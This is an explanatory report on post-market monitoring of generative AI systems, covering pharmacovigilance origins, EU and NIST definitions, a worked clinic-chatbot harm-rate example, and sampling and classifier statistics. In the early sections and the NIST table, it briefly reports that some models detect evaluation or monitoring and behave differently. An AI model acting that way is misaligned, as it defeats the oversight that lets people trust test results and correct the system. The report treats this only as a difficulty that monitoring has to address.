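# Post-market monitoring of generative AI systems, and how it differs from incident response, performance evaluation and periodic audit

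## What is post-market monitoring, and how did it come to be applied to generative AI?

Post-market monitoring means following a plan to keep collecting and reviewing experience from the use of a released system, to learn whether someone needs to act. Americans usually call it post-deployment monitoring. It is mainly the responsibility of the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system (or has it developed) and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers often depend on deployers, organisations such as hospitals or banks that use the system in their own work. Monitoring covers who uses the system, for what, under which conditions and with what effects, and it continues whether or not anything has gone wrong.

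Incident response means containing the harm from a known or suspected incident, investigating and reporting it, and repairing the cause. Performance evaluation means scoring a system's outputs against a standard of quality, before or after release. An audit is an examination against stated criteria, at a set time, that ends in a documented judgement. All three can use the same logs as post-market monitoring, and in a small company the same engineers may do all four, so the distinctions are less obvious in practice.

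A generative AI system produces new text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. Users can type almost anything into it, so testers cannot try every input beforehand, and the same request can produce different answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this variability as one reason why tests before release cannot settle how a system will behave in use. It also notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so a good test result may partly reflect behaviour specific to tests.

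Generative AI systems also serve many purposes. One chatbot may draft a landlord's letter, debug a payroll script and explain a blood test. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most risk management standards for AI predate such general-purpose systems and address narrow ones. Generative AI products also keep changing after release. A provider can swap the underlying model overnight, and participants in NIST's workshops described trouble keeping up with vendors who release quickly and add features to AI products already in use.

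### Origins in medicines and medical devices

Medicine regulators faced several of these difficulties first. The safety monitoring of medicines is called pharmacovigilance. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* (Fornasier, Francescon and colleagues, 2018) dates its beginnings to January 1848, when Hannah Greener, a girl from the north of England, died after receiving chloroform for an operation on an infected toenail. Investigators never established what had killed her. After more such deaths, the medical journal *The Lancet* set up a commission, which urged doctors in England and the colonies to report deaths under anaesthesia. In 1937, a medicine made with a toxic solvent killed 107 people in the United States, and a 1938 law required manufacturers there to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

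Thalidomide shifted attention to what happens after a drug goes on sale. In 1961 an Australian doctor named McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that malformations had affected as many as 20% of babies whose mothers took the drug in pregnancy, compared with about 1.5% of babies normally. A German doctor, Lenz, also suspected the drug at around the same time. Governments then set up systems to collect such reports from doctors. The United Kingdom introduced the Yellow Card, a form for reporting suspected drug reactions, in 1964, and ten countries joined the World Health Organization's international monitoring programme in 1968.

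Better trials would not have removed the need for this, partly because a rare harm may not appear among the patients studied before approval. According to *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs*, a page from the US Food and Drug Administration, those studies include several hundred to several thousand patients. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients contains no case is (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 74%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one case would require roughly 30,000 patients, and one case would not show that the drug caused it.

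Trials are also selective. FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), guidance that regulators and industry from Europe, Japan and the United States drew up together, recommends that manufacturers state which groups their trials missed or barely covered, such as children, the elderly, pregnant women and people with liver or kidney disease. Once the drug is on sale, it can reach all of these groups, in settings unlike a trial and in large numbers within a short time. Doctors also prescribe it for conditions that the regulator never approved, and patients take it irregularly. *A Data-Driven Reference Standard for Adverse Drug Reaction (RS-ADR) Signal Assessment* lists both among the reasons trials miss harmful reactions. In 2012, European law expanded its definition of "adverse reaction" to cover medication errors, misuse and uses outside the terms of the authorisation, as Fornasier and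 colleagues describe.

Safety problems with drugs are often discovered after approval. According to *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the FDA gave accelerated approval to 52 new cancer drugs between 2011 and 2020 and later took some safety action on 36 of them, at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions were new warnings, but two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Accelerated approval lets a drug onto the market on earlier evidence than usual, so the rate for drugs in general is probably lower. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of all new medicines approved between 2001 and 2010 needed significant safety action. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call such discoveries part of the "normal, natural history of approved drugs". A late discovery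 doesn't necessarily mean that the original reviewers did poor work.

Regulators gather some of this later knowledge through what FDA's *The Sentinel Initiative* calls "passive surveillance", in which the agency relies on manufacturers, doctors and patients to report suspected reactions. These reports can reveal rare events that trials missed, but they are often incomplete. According to the FDA guidance, the number of reports also depends on how long the drug has been on sale, what regulators are doing and media attention. Because nobody knows how many reactions go unreported, the reports can't reliably show how common a reaction is.

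Analysts partly work around this by comparing reports with other reports. The proportional reporting ratio is the share of one drug's reports that mention a given reaction, divided by the same share for other drugs. If 5% of the reports on a drug mention liver injury, against 1% of the reports on all others, the ratio is 5 and someone should read the cases. A pattern that calls for a closer look in this way is known as a signal. The ratio does not measure the size of the risk. Choosing the threshold for a signal also takes judgement, because a high threshold misses real problems and a low one produces false alarms. The guidance adds that a problem may exist even when there is no signal.

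Active surveillance seeks out adverse events through a continuous, pre-organised process, with the aim of counting all of them. Staff may review medical records at a sample of hospitals (sentinel sites). They may also identify a drug's users from prescription data and send questionnaires to the patients or their doctors at fixed intervals, or enrol users in a registry and follow them over time. Because the investigators know roughly how many people they are watching, they can often estimate how frequently a harm occurs, which they cannot do from reports alone. The drawbacks are cost, small and unrepresentative samples, and doctors who do not return questionnaires. In 2007 the US Congress ordered the FDA to build an active system, and in May 2008 the agency launched Sentinel, which lets it start its own safety evaluations. The FDA presented Sentinel as an addition to its reporting programmes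 and kept those running.

The distinction between passive and active surveillance applies fairly well to AI. A "report a problem" button is passive surveillance, while a provider's weekly review of a random sample of conversations is active. Familiar biases apply too. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops expected users to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Another complained that AI incident monitoring depends on news coverage, much as reports on medicines rise and fall with media attention.

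The comparison with medicines has limits. A tablet sold in June contains the same molecule as one sold in March, and its label states what it is for. A general-purpose chatbot may run on a different model in June than in March, and its users decide what to do with it. A report that "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" is therefore hard to use without knowing the version, the task and the instructions the system had at the time.

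The wording that eventually reached AI law came from medical device regulation. The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines postmarket surveillance of devices as the "active, systematic, scientifically valid" collection, analysis and interpretation of data about a marketed device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) counts software among medical devices, so some AI products came under device surveillance rules before Europe had an AI law. It requires manufacturers to maintain a systematic procedure to "proactively collect and review experience" from their devices and determine whether they need to take corrective or preventive action. A separate term, "market surveillance", covers checks by public authorities.

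### Two official definitions

European lawmakers reused much of this sentence for the EU AI Act. Article 3(25), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a post-market monitoring system as all activities that providers carry out "to collect and review experience gained from the use of AI systems" in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The Act's definition of an AI system includes machines that generate "content", so the monitoring definition covers chatbots as well as credit-scoring programs.

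The AI version adds "the use of" to the device text, which puts the weight on what people do with the system. It also lacks the word "proactively", which was in the Commission's original proposal, as Digital Policy Alert's *TITLE I* page shows, but was dropped before the final text. Read alone, Article 3(25) would therefore cover a provider that merely waits for complaints. The operative duty is stricter. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 72* page, the monitoring system for a high-risk AI product must "actively and systematically" collect data throughout the product's lifetime. The lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 155, on the same site. They wanted providers to learn from experience and correct faults in time, and they had in mind systems that continue to "learn" after release.

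NIST's definition is much wider. Rao and colleagues define monitoring as "any type of measurement" of a system in at least partial operation, such as tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. It may be continuous but need not be. The definition covers the system and whatever interacts with it directly, but not measurements of society at large, such as how fast AI is spreading.

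The breadth makes more sense given that their history of monitoring runs through software engineering. By 2008 developers were converging on DevOps, which builds automated checks into the development and running of software, and MLOps later did the same for machine learning. Developers who work this way count a nightly test on a live service as part of monitoring. In medicine, by contrast, surveillance after approval exists to find problems that the tests before approval could not.

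The report draws on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025, and on a review that began with 23 papers and grew to 87. About 200 outside experts took part in the workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The results are good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but they don't show which monitoring methods work. The table lists the six categories that came out of the sorting, each with one difficulty raised by participants or in the literature.

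| NIST category | What it measures | A reported difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Correct answers to check outputs against often arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service | Logs lie scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, including quality and transparency | Organisations often do not know whether the users are children, doctors or office staff |
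| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and guidelines | Many organisations do not look for breaches of their own terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Properties with wide effects on people | A harm spread over thousands of users may be invisible in any single case |

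Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while security made up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have underexplored human factors, though they concede that the categories overlap.

Some ordinary activities count as monitoring under one definition but not clearly under the other. If a provider reruns the same benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, on its released chatbot every Monday, that is monitoring under NIST's definition, which includes evaluation. It hardly counts under Article 3(25), because the questions come from a test set and the provider learns nothing from anyone's use of the system. Similarly, an outside auditor's two-week check of whether the chatbot complies with the law closely resembles NIST's compliance monitoring, but Article 3(25) covers only what providers do.

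The two definitions are closer on incidents. Reports of harm are experience from use, so collecting them counts as monitoring under both. Rao and colleagues treat incident monitoring as a method that cuts across their six categories rather than as a separate category. Neither definition covers repair, since one is limited to measurement and the European wording ends at identifying the need for action.

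It is still unsettled whether monitoring is one of four activities or the name for all of them. One of NIST's participants asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and NIST's *New Report*, the agency's March 2026 announcement of the publication, lists the relationship between the two among the open questions. Ziosi and colleagues note that most risk management standards include "monitoring and review" as an activity that runs across all stages of the work, which supports the broader reading. That reading also suits an organisation that wants one team and one set of logs. But it would let a provider rerun a quality test every month, call it monitoring, and never find out who uses the system or what for. That would be difficult to defend under Article 3(25), which requires monitoring to draw on experience gained from use.

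## What are conditions of use, and why do they alter the risk?

An AI system's conditions of use are who uses it and for which tasks; which instructions, data, tools and model version it uses; and how people check its answers and how much they rely on them. Reliance matters because a wrong answer that nobody acts on does little harm. Most of these conditions can change without the provider changing the model.

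A clinic might put a chatbot on its website to answer questions about appointments. For each condition, the table gives one change that would make the chatbot riskier.

| Condition | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults book for themselves | Parents ask on behalf of small children |
| Tasks | Opening hours, rescheduling | Which painkiller is safe with a blood thinner |
| Instructions and connected data | The chatbot answers only from the clinic's website | The clinic connects a folder of medicine leaflets, some of them out of date |
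| Tools and permissions | It can read the calendar | It can cancel bookings and request repeat prescriptions |
| Model version | The version that the clinic tested | A version that answers medical questions the old one declined |
| Human checking | A receptionist approves each reply | Replies go straight to patients |
| Reliance | Patients ring to confirm | Patients act on the reply alone |

Researchers have measured a few of these effects in real products. The June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series of reports on how people use its Claude models, examined how human involvement varies with the tool (Anthropic, 2026). A classifier rated how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, a programming tool, scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in the chat app and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of that gap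 came from people delegating more when doing the same tasks. Claude Code runs on the strongest models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only conversations on its Sonnet models. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in chat and Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Someone who takes part in 13 rounds has 13 chances to notice a mistake, though the figures don't show whether anyone noticed one.

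The trade site PPC Land reports that, in a million conversations Anthropic analysed from one week in February 2026, people who had used Claude for six months or more succeeded more often than newcomers. The difference persisted after Anthropic controlled for task, model and country. Some of the difference may arise because people who got poor results gave up before six months. Even so, an influx of new users could plausibly lower a system's success rate without any change to the system.

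It is harder for outsiders to track changes to the model version and its instructions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) lists six models that had run ChatGPT by then, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. It also says that OpenAI occasionally updates a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its system prompt (the standing instructions that accompany every query).

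### How a change in use changes the harm rate

The effect of a changing mix is simple to calculate:

overall harm rate = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of use × harm rate in that condition)

The shares must add up to 100%. For the clinic, the harm rate is the percentage of answers with a harmful error, such as a wrong dose or scan date. Suppose harmful errors occur in 0.1% of administrative answers and 2% of medication answers, and that medication questions grow from 5% to 20% of use.

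| Situation | Administrative | Medication | Overall rate in use | Result on the launch test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 95% × 0.1% = 0.095% | 5% × 2% = 0.1% | 0.195% | 0.195% |
| More medication questions | 80% × 0.1% = 0.08% | 20% × 2% = 0.4% | 0.48% | 0.195% |
| The same, with a better model | 80% × 0.1% = 0.08% | 20% × 1% = 0.2% | 0.28% | 0.145% |
| The same, with the old model and a nurse | 80% × 0.1% = 0.08% | 20% × 0.2% = 0.04% | 0.12% | 0.195% |

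The rate of harmful answers rises to about two and a half times its original level between the first two rows, from roughly 20 in every 10,000 to 48. The model has not changed and handles each kind of question as well as before. If the clinic reruns a test set with the launch mix of questions, it will still get 0.195%.

The third row shows that the result of such a test can improve even when patients receive more harmful answers than they did at launch. If a new model halves the error rate on medication questions, the test result improves to 0.145%. The clinic should still welcome the new model, since the old one would now be giving harmful answers 0.48% of the time, but the better test result doesn't mean that patients are safer than they were at launch.

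In the last row, a nurse reads the medication answers and catches nine in ten harmful errors before they reach anyone. The share of medication questions can then quadruple, and the clinic's rate will still be below its original level. If the nurse later becomes too busy to check, the rate returns to 0.48%, and the test result again doesn't change.

A partial remedy is to score each kind of question separately and weight the scores by current use. This requires data on current use. It also assumes that the error rate within each category stays constant, but it may change if, for example, early medication questions are about when to take an antibiotic and later ones are about combining four drugs. Nor can this method account for categories missing from the test set, since they have no scores to weight.

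### What people use chatbots for

Real shifts in use have been as large as the clinic's. Chatterji and colleagues, all but one affiliated with OpenAI, sampled about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. A language model sorted the messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read them. The sample covers only consumer accounts and excludes deleted conversations, as well as users who had opted out of model training, gave their age as under 18 or were not logged in. It therefore largely misses children and business customers, and a monitoring team would want to know about both.

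The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Total volume grew from 451 million to 2,627 million messages a day over the same period, so non-work messages multiplied by eight while work messages roughly tripled. Even if the mix had not changed, six times as many messages at a constant harm rate would mean six times as many harms. The change in mix came mostly from existing users changing how they used the system, so a provider that monitored only new sign-ups would have missed most of it.

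The topics of messages also changed. Writing fell from 36% to 24% of messages in the year to July 2025, while seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health, stayed at about 29%. Technical help fell from 12% to around 5%, perhaps because programmers had moved to other tools.

In the newest comparable study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export and share their complete ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Personal use made up 55–64% of conversations in every country, with work and coursework at about a fifth each. The participants were recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online piecework. They were mostly young, and two thirds were men, so the shares describe this group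 rather than the populations of the four countries.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the conversations twice, once with OpenAI's 24 categories and once with software that groups similar conversations without a preset list of topics. The second method separated uses that OpenAI's categories combine. Health and wellness was the largest group in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%), and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan (7.2%). Religious questions formed a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan. OpenAI's broad heading "Practical Guidance" covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. This is a serious problem for the harm-rate formula because the risky part of such a category can double while the category's total stays the same.

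They also found growth in what they call "expressing", in which users share feelings or personal circumstances. By the end it made up roughly a fifth of conversations in every country. That figure is doubtful, because a person who checked the classifier's labels found that only 35% of the conversations marked as expressing really were. The growth is more convincing, because among 449 people with long histories, the share rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. One of the researchers read 400 of these conversations, and nearly all also contained a request. One user, for example, listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A test of emotional support and a separate test of medical accuracy could both miss that combination.

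OpenAI now regularly publishes its own statistics. Its *Signals individual data* (2026) runs to September 2026, again without business accounts. Some of the headlines are easy to misread. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that users have tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up. This count is cumulative and cannot fall, so it doesn't show that anyone's habits became more varied. The main figure behind the title of OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) compares settings, although the title suggests a trend over time. People are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT carry out a task at work as outside it.

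A provider would also be taking a large risk if it assumed that use of its chatbot changes in the same way as use of others. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot with WildChat, a public collection from a different chatbot. The number of user messages per conversation grew about 1.5 times on Copilot but fell slightly in WildChat. Information gathering dropped from 22.7% to 11.3% of WildChat use, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found that information seeking grew on ChatGPT. The categories and periods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

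Health advice is probably the best-documented case of chatbot use expanding beyond its original purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 138,000 donated conversations, found that health topics rose by 33% and mental health topics by 19% between conversations with GPT-3.5 and those with the later GPT-4o. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) found that 32% of US adults had used any AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Most wanted quick advice, and some had trouble affording or reaching a doctor. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that some Americans use chatbots to help diagnose themselves. OpenAI may well have expected some medical questions, since people had long typed symptoms into search engines, and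 its topic list had a health category by 2025, but health use on this scale goes far beyond a research preview.

Professional use may be moving in the same direction. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing work tasks on consumer accounts, but it doesn't identify who is doing this work. If some are hospital staff, a hospital that monitors only its approved tools would miss this use. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe complained of this lack of visibility into personal accounts and devices.

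### When a change in use deserves attention

Not every shift should be treated as a warning, partly because usage data don't reveal intent. Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their categories often concern what the user wants, which they never observe directly, and OpenAI describes the labels in its public statistics as inferred. A question about how much paracetamol is dangerous could come from a worried parent, a student nurse or someone considering self-harm, and a count of such questions doesn't distinguish between them.

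Usage data also don't show what people do after they get an answer. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of the 63 followed the advice and 12 cross-checked it, so at least 18 followed it without cross-checking. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites. The sample is small and chatbots have improved since, but conversation logs would not have contained these numbers. Yam reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether it was correct.

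The harm rates in the formula have the same weakness, because estimating them requires connecting uses with their consequences. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue for combining data on where organisations build models into products, how people use those products, and which incidents and impacts follow. The usual lists of what to record cover less than this. Pratt and Tanjaya, in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, suggest that providers share data on usage by sector, geography and purpose, among other things. Their list of usage information omits human checking and reliance, and they found that providers generally share little of the information it does include.

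Many shifts are also harmless. In the March edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) reported that coursework had fallen from 19% to 12% of conversations while personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because students in some countries were on winter break. Its June figures show that personal use climbed from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions reached eight times their normal level the day before the US filing deadline. A monitoring team can avoid some false alarms by comparing a week with the same week a year earlier. But some predictable changes are still risky. Medical questions and requests for emotional support also increase at weekends, when a clinic may have nobody available to check the answers.

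A shift towards riskier questions can even be good on balance. A patient who asks the clinic's chatbot about a missed dose at midnight might otherwise guess. The harm rate measures only the errors, not any benefit from the 98% of medication answers without a harmful one. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found people using ChatGPT as a first source of health information in countries with few doctors per head, but they say their data cannot show whether this leaves people better off. If medication questions increase, the clinic might reasonably keep the service and pay a pharmacist to review the answers.

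The size of a shift in use is therefore a poor guide to its importance. In the clinic, each percentage point of use that moves from administrative to medication questions adds about two harmful answers per 10,000, while a 30-point move from opening hours to parking adds practically none. A change deserves a closer look if it takes the system towards tasks or users with a higher harm rate, removes a human check, or introduces a use that nobody has tested and whose harm rate is therefore unknown.

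Rare uses can matter as much as common ones. Suppose 0.5% of the clinic's questions come from parents asking about doses for infants, and 20% of the answers to them contain a harmful error. These errors add 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate of harmful errors, as much as all the medication questions did at launch. A random sample of 200 conversations would contain one such question on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none, so the clinic would need to search for them.

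## How is a deployed generative system monitored, step by step?

Monitoring runs in a cycle. The responsible team writes down what it assumed at release, chooses indicators that would show an assumption failing, and sets the thresholds at which someone must look closer. It then collects data, looks for signals, investigates them, decides what to do, acts and revises the plan. The clinic's website chatbot is small enough to illustrate a whole cycle. Suppose it handles 2,000 conversations a week, or about 100,000 a year.

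The clinic and its supplier would normally share the work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes developers responsible for tracking technical stability and drift. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, its behaviour or the relation between them. The paper makes the adopting organisation responsible for monitoring whether the product is safe in daily work and, for consumer products, how people use it. Here the supplier might notice that a new model refuses more questions, but only the clinic could notice that its receptionists had stopped reading replies before approving them.

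### Assumptions, indicators and thresholds

An assumption has to be specific enough to turn out false. "The chatbot is safe for patients" gives nobody anything to measure. The clinic's plan might begin like this:

| Assumption at release | Indicator | What triggers a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% of questions concern medication | Weekly share of medication questions | A sustained rise |
| Adults ask for themselves | Conversations that mention a child's age or weight | Any question about a dose for an infant |
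| A receptionist checks every reply | Share of replies approved within five seconds | More than 20% in a week |
| The model stays the same | Version number in the log | Any change |
| At most 2% of medication answers contain a harmful error | Errors that a nurse finds in 200 answers a month | Eight errors, or one that could have seriously injured someone |

The last threshold is set at eight errors in 200 answers because a system with a 2% error rate would reach it by chance in only about one month in 20. Such a system makes four errors in 200 answers on average, but chance alone would produce five or more in over a third of months, so a threshold of five would lead to frequent needless investigations. With the higher threshold, a moderate worsening could go unnoticed for a while, so the clinic adds a separate trigger for a single grave error.

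Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The first fortnight after launch makes a poor baseline, because staff are still trying the chatbot out and patients are curious about it. Participants also raised Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop working once people are under pressure to improve it. If the clinic's manager praises receptionists for keeping quick approvals below 20%, some will wait six seconds before clicking so that their approvals don't count as quick.

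Choosing what to measure is harder for a system with many uses. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues for monitoring the capabilities that many tasks share rather than each task separately. If the chatbot starts misreading dates, the fault could affect appointments, prescription renewals and vaccination reminders, and one check on dates might find it sooner than three checks on tasks. Monitoring shared capabilities saves work, but it can't replace monitoring the tasks, because a date error that is a nuisance in a booking is dangerous in a course of antibiotics.

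*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate statistical tests for a change in the data and a decline in performance. The clinic's table has an indicator for each. The paper also cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release, so even a one-page table would give the clinic more of a plan than most of those tools had.

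### Where the data come from

Most monitoring starts from logs. A useful log entry for the clinic records the question, the reply, the time, the model version, the standing instructions, any leaflet the chatbot consulted and whether a receptionist edited the text. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented case to show why these details matter. A health system adopts an assistant that drafts doctors' notes, and some months later its safety office notices delays in following up abnormal test results. To find out whether the assistant contributed, reviewers need to know which version and settings were active at each visit, who approved the wider rollout, and how often doctors accepted a draft almost unedited. In practice, such records are often scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads.

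Logs also end with the conversation, so they don't record what the patient did next. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a standard record of each use of AI in clinical care that hospitals can link to patients' outcomes. This would supply some of the missing information for hospital tools but much less for chatbots that people use at home, and privacy law limits which records anyone may link.

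#### Samples read by people

A nurse who reads conversations can notice things that nobody thought to count, such as a reply that is accurate but frightening. She can also judge an answer in context, if someone knows the right answer. But she can read only a limited number of conversations. If she finds no harmful error in 200 medication answers, the true rate could still be well above zero.

When a sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit on the true error rate. If that rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen answers is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. For 200 answers with no errors, the 95% upper bound is 3/200, or 1.5%. To lower the bound to 0.2%, the nurse would have to read 1,500 answers without finding an error.

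The rule assumes that she recognises every error she reads. If she catches only 60% of them, the bound becomes 3/(0.6 × 200), or 2.5%, and the clean sample no longer shows that the rate is below the 2% assumed at launch. The sample must also be random, so the clinic can't mix in the results of its separate search for questions about infants.

#### Automated classifiers

A classifier is a program that sorts conversations into categories, and it is now often a language model with written instructions. It can read every conversation, which the nurse cannot, but when the thing it looks for is rare, its false positives can outnumber the real cases.

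Two numbers describe these errors. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged share therefore mixes real cases with false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

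Suppose the clinic wants to know how often patients describe an emergency, such as chest pain, to a chatbot meant for appointments. Its classifier flags 0.6% of conversations, with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity. The true share is then (0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.001/0.795, or about 0.13%. In a year's 100,000 conversations the numbers look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
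|---|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 101 | 25 | 126 |
| Other conversations | 499 | 99,375 | 99,874 |
| Total | 600 | 99,400 | 100,000 |

Five flags in six are false, although the classifier is right about more than 99% of conversations. Small errors in the specificity also change the corrected figure considerably. The true share would come out at 0.25% if the specificity were really 99.6%, and at zero if it were 99.4%. Estimating specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 19,000 hand-checked conversations. Reading a sample of the flags takes less work. If 17 of 100 are real, about 0.1% of all conversations are emergencies that the classifier caught, and dividing by the sensitivity again gives a true share of about 0.13%. The clinic would still need to estimate the sensitivity, which requires looking for cases that the classifier missed.

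Providers work with much rarer categories than this. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US conversations, and about 0.002% violated the company's election rules. In a sample of 250,000, 0.002% is five conversations, and a classifier with 99.99% specificity would wrongly flag about 25. The reliability of such small counts therefore depends on how well the individual flags are checked.

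#### Feedback and complaints

A thumbs-down button costs almost nothing and sometimes provides the first sign of a problem, but it has the usual biases of passive surveillance. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that people stay silent when reporting takes too much effort or when they don't know they can. A more serious problem for a medical chatbot is that patients can't report an error they don't recognise, and they may well give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer that sounds friendly and confident.

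Complaints to the clinic contain more detail than button presses, but they are fewer and usually come after the harm. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* says they are unlikely to be enough on their own. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) says the same and combines live feedback from clinicians with scoring against written criteria, controlled experiments, and technical and cost monitoring.

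Complaints are still a useful way to detect faults. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. One would expect automated monitoring to work best in professionally run services like these.

#### Surveys, field studies and public forums

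Surveys can cover things that no log contains, such as whether the patient followed the advice, but the results depend on memory and on who replies. AI has made long interviews much cheaper. Anthropic reports that almost 81,000 people in 159 countries took part in a study using Anthropic Interviewer, a tool in which Claude conducts the interviews. The company built it to complement its automated analysis of conversations. Participants chose to take part, so even a sample this large may not be representative.

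Surveys and logs can also give different results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* describes a November 2026 study of 207,049 research-related sessions. Data analysis was the main activity in the logs, at 33.7% of Claude sessions, but surveyed scientists ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important for results. These findings are compatible, since people don't necessarily use a tool most for the work they consider most important.

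In a field study, an observer watches people use the system. Two mornings at the clinic's reception desk might reveal that staff approve replies in batches while on the phone, which would appear in the log only as a run of quick clicks. Field studies are slow and cover few sites, and people may behave better when watched. One participant in the NIST workshops complained of waiting months for approval, even for studies exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research.

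Public forums can reveal problems that no single deployer would notice, for instance when patients of several clinics post the same odd answer. Users also share ways around a system's restrictions there. But a post often lacks the model version and the full conversation, some posts are jokes or fakes, and one popular screenshot can lead to hundreds of repeat posts. The clinic should treat a post as a reason to search its own logs, and never count posts as cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that public databases such as the AI Incident Database accept reports from anyone, which gives people harmed by a system another place to report problems if the company does not listen.

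### How Clio summarises conversations

Reading samples, running classifiers and sending out surveys all require someone to decide in advance what to sample or ask. Clio, which Anthropic built to study the use of Claude, starts from the conversations and looks for patterns in them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Simple facts, such as the number of messages, need no model.
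2. Software converts each written answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm known as k-means then sorts them into groups, or clusters, around common centres.
3. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. A model arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad headings down to thousands of narrow topics, which analysts explore on a map or a tree.

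Four layers protect privacy. The first model has instructions to leave out private details. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that writes the cluster descriptions must also omit private information. A final model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information, so analysts see only the remaining clusters.

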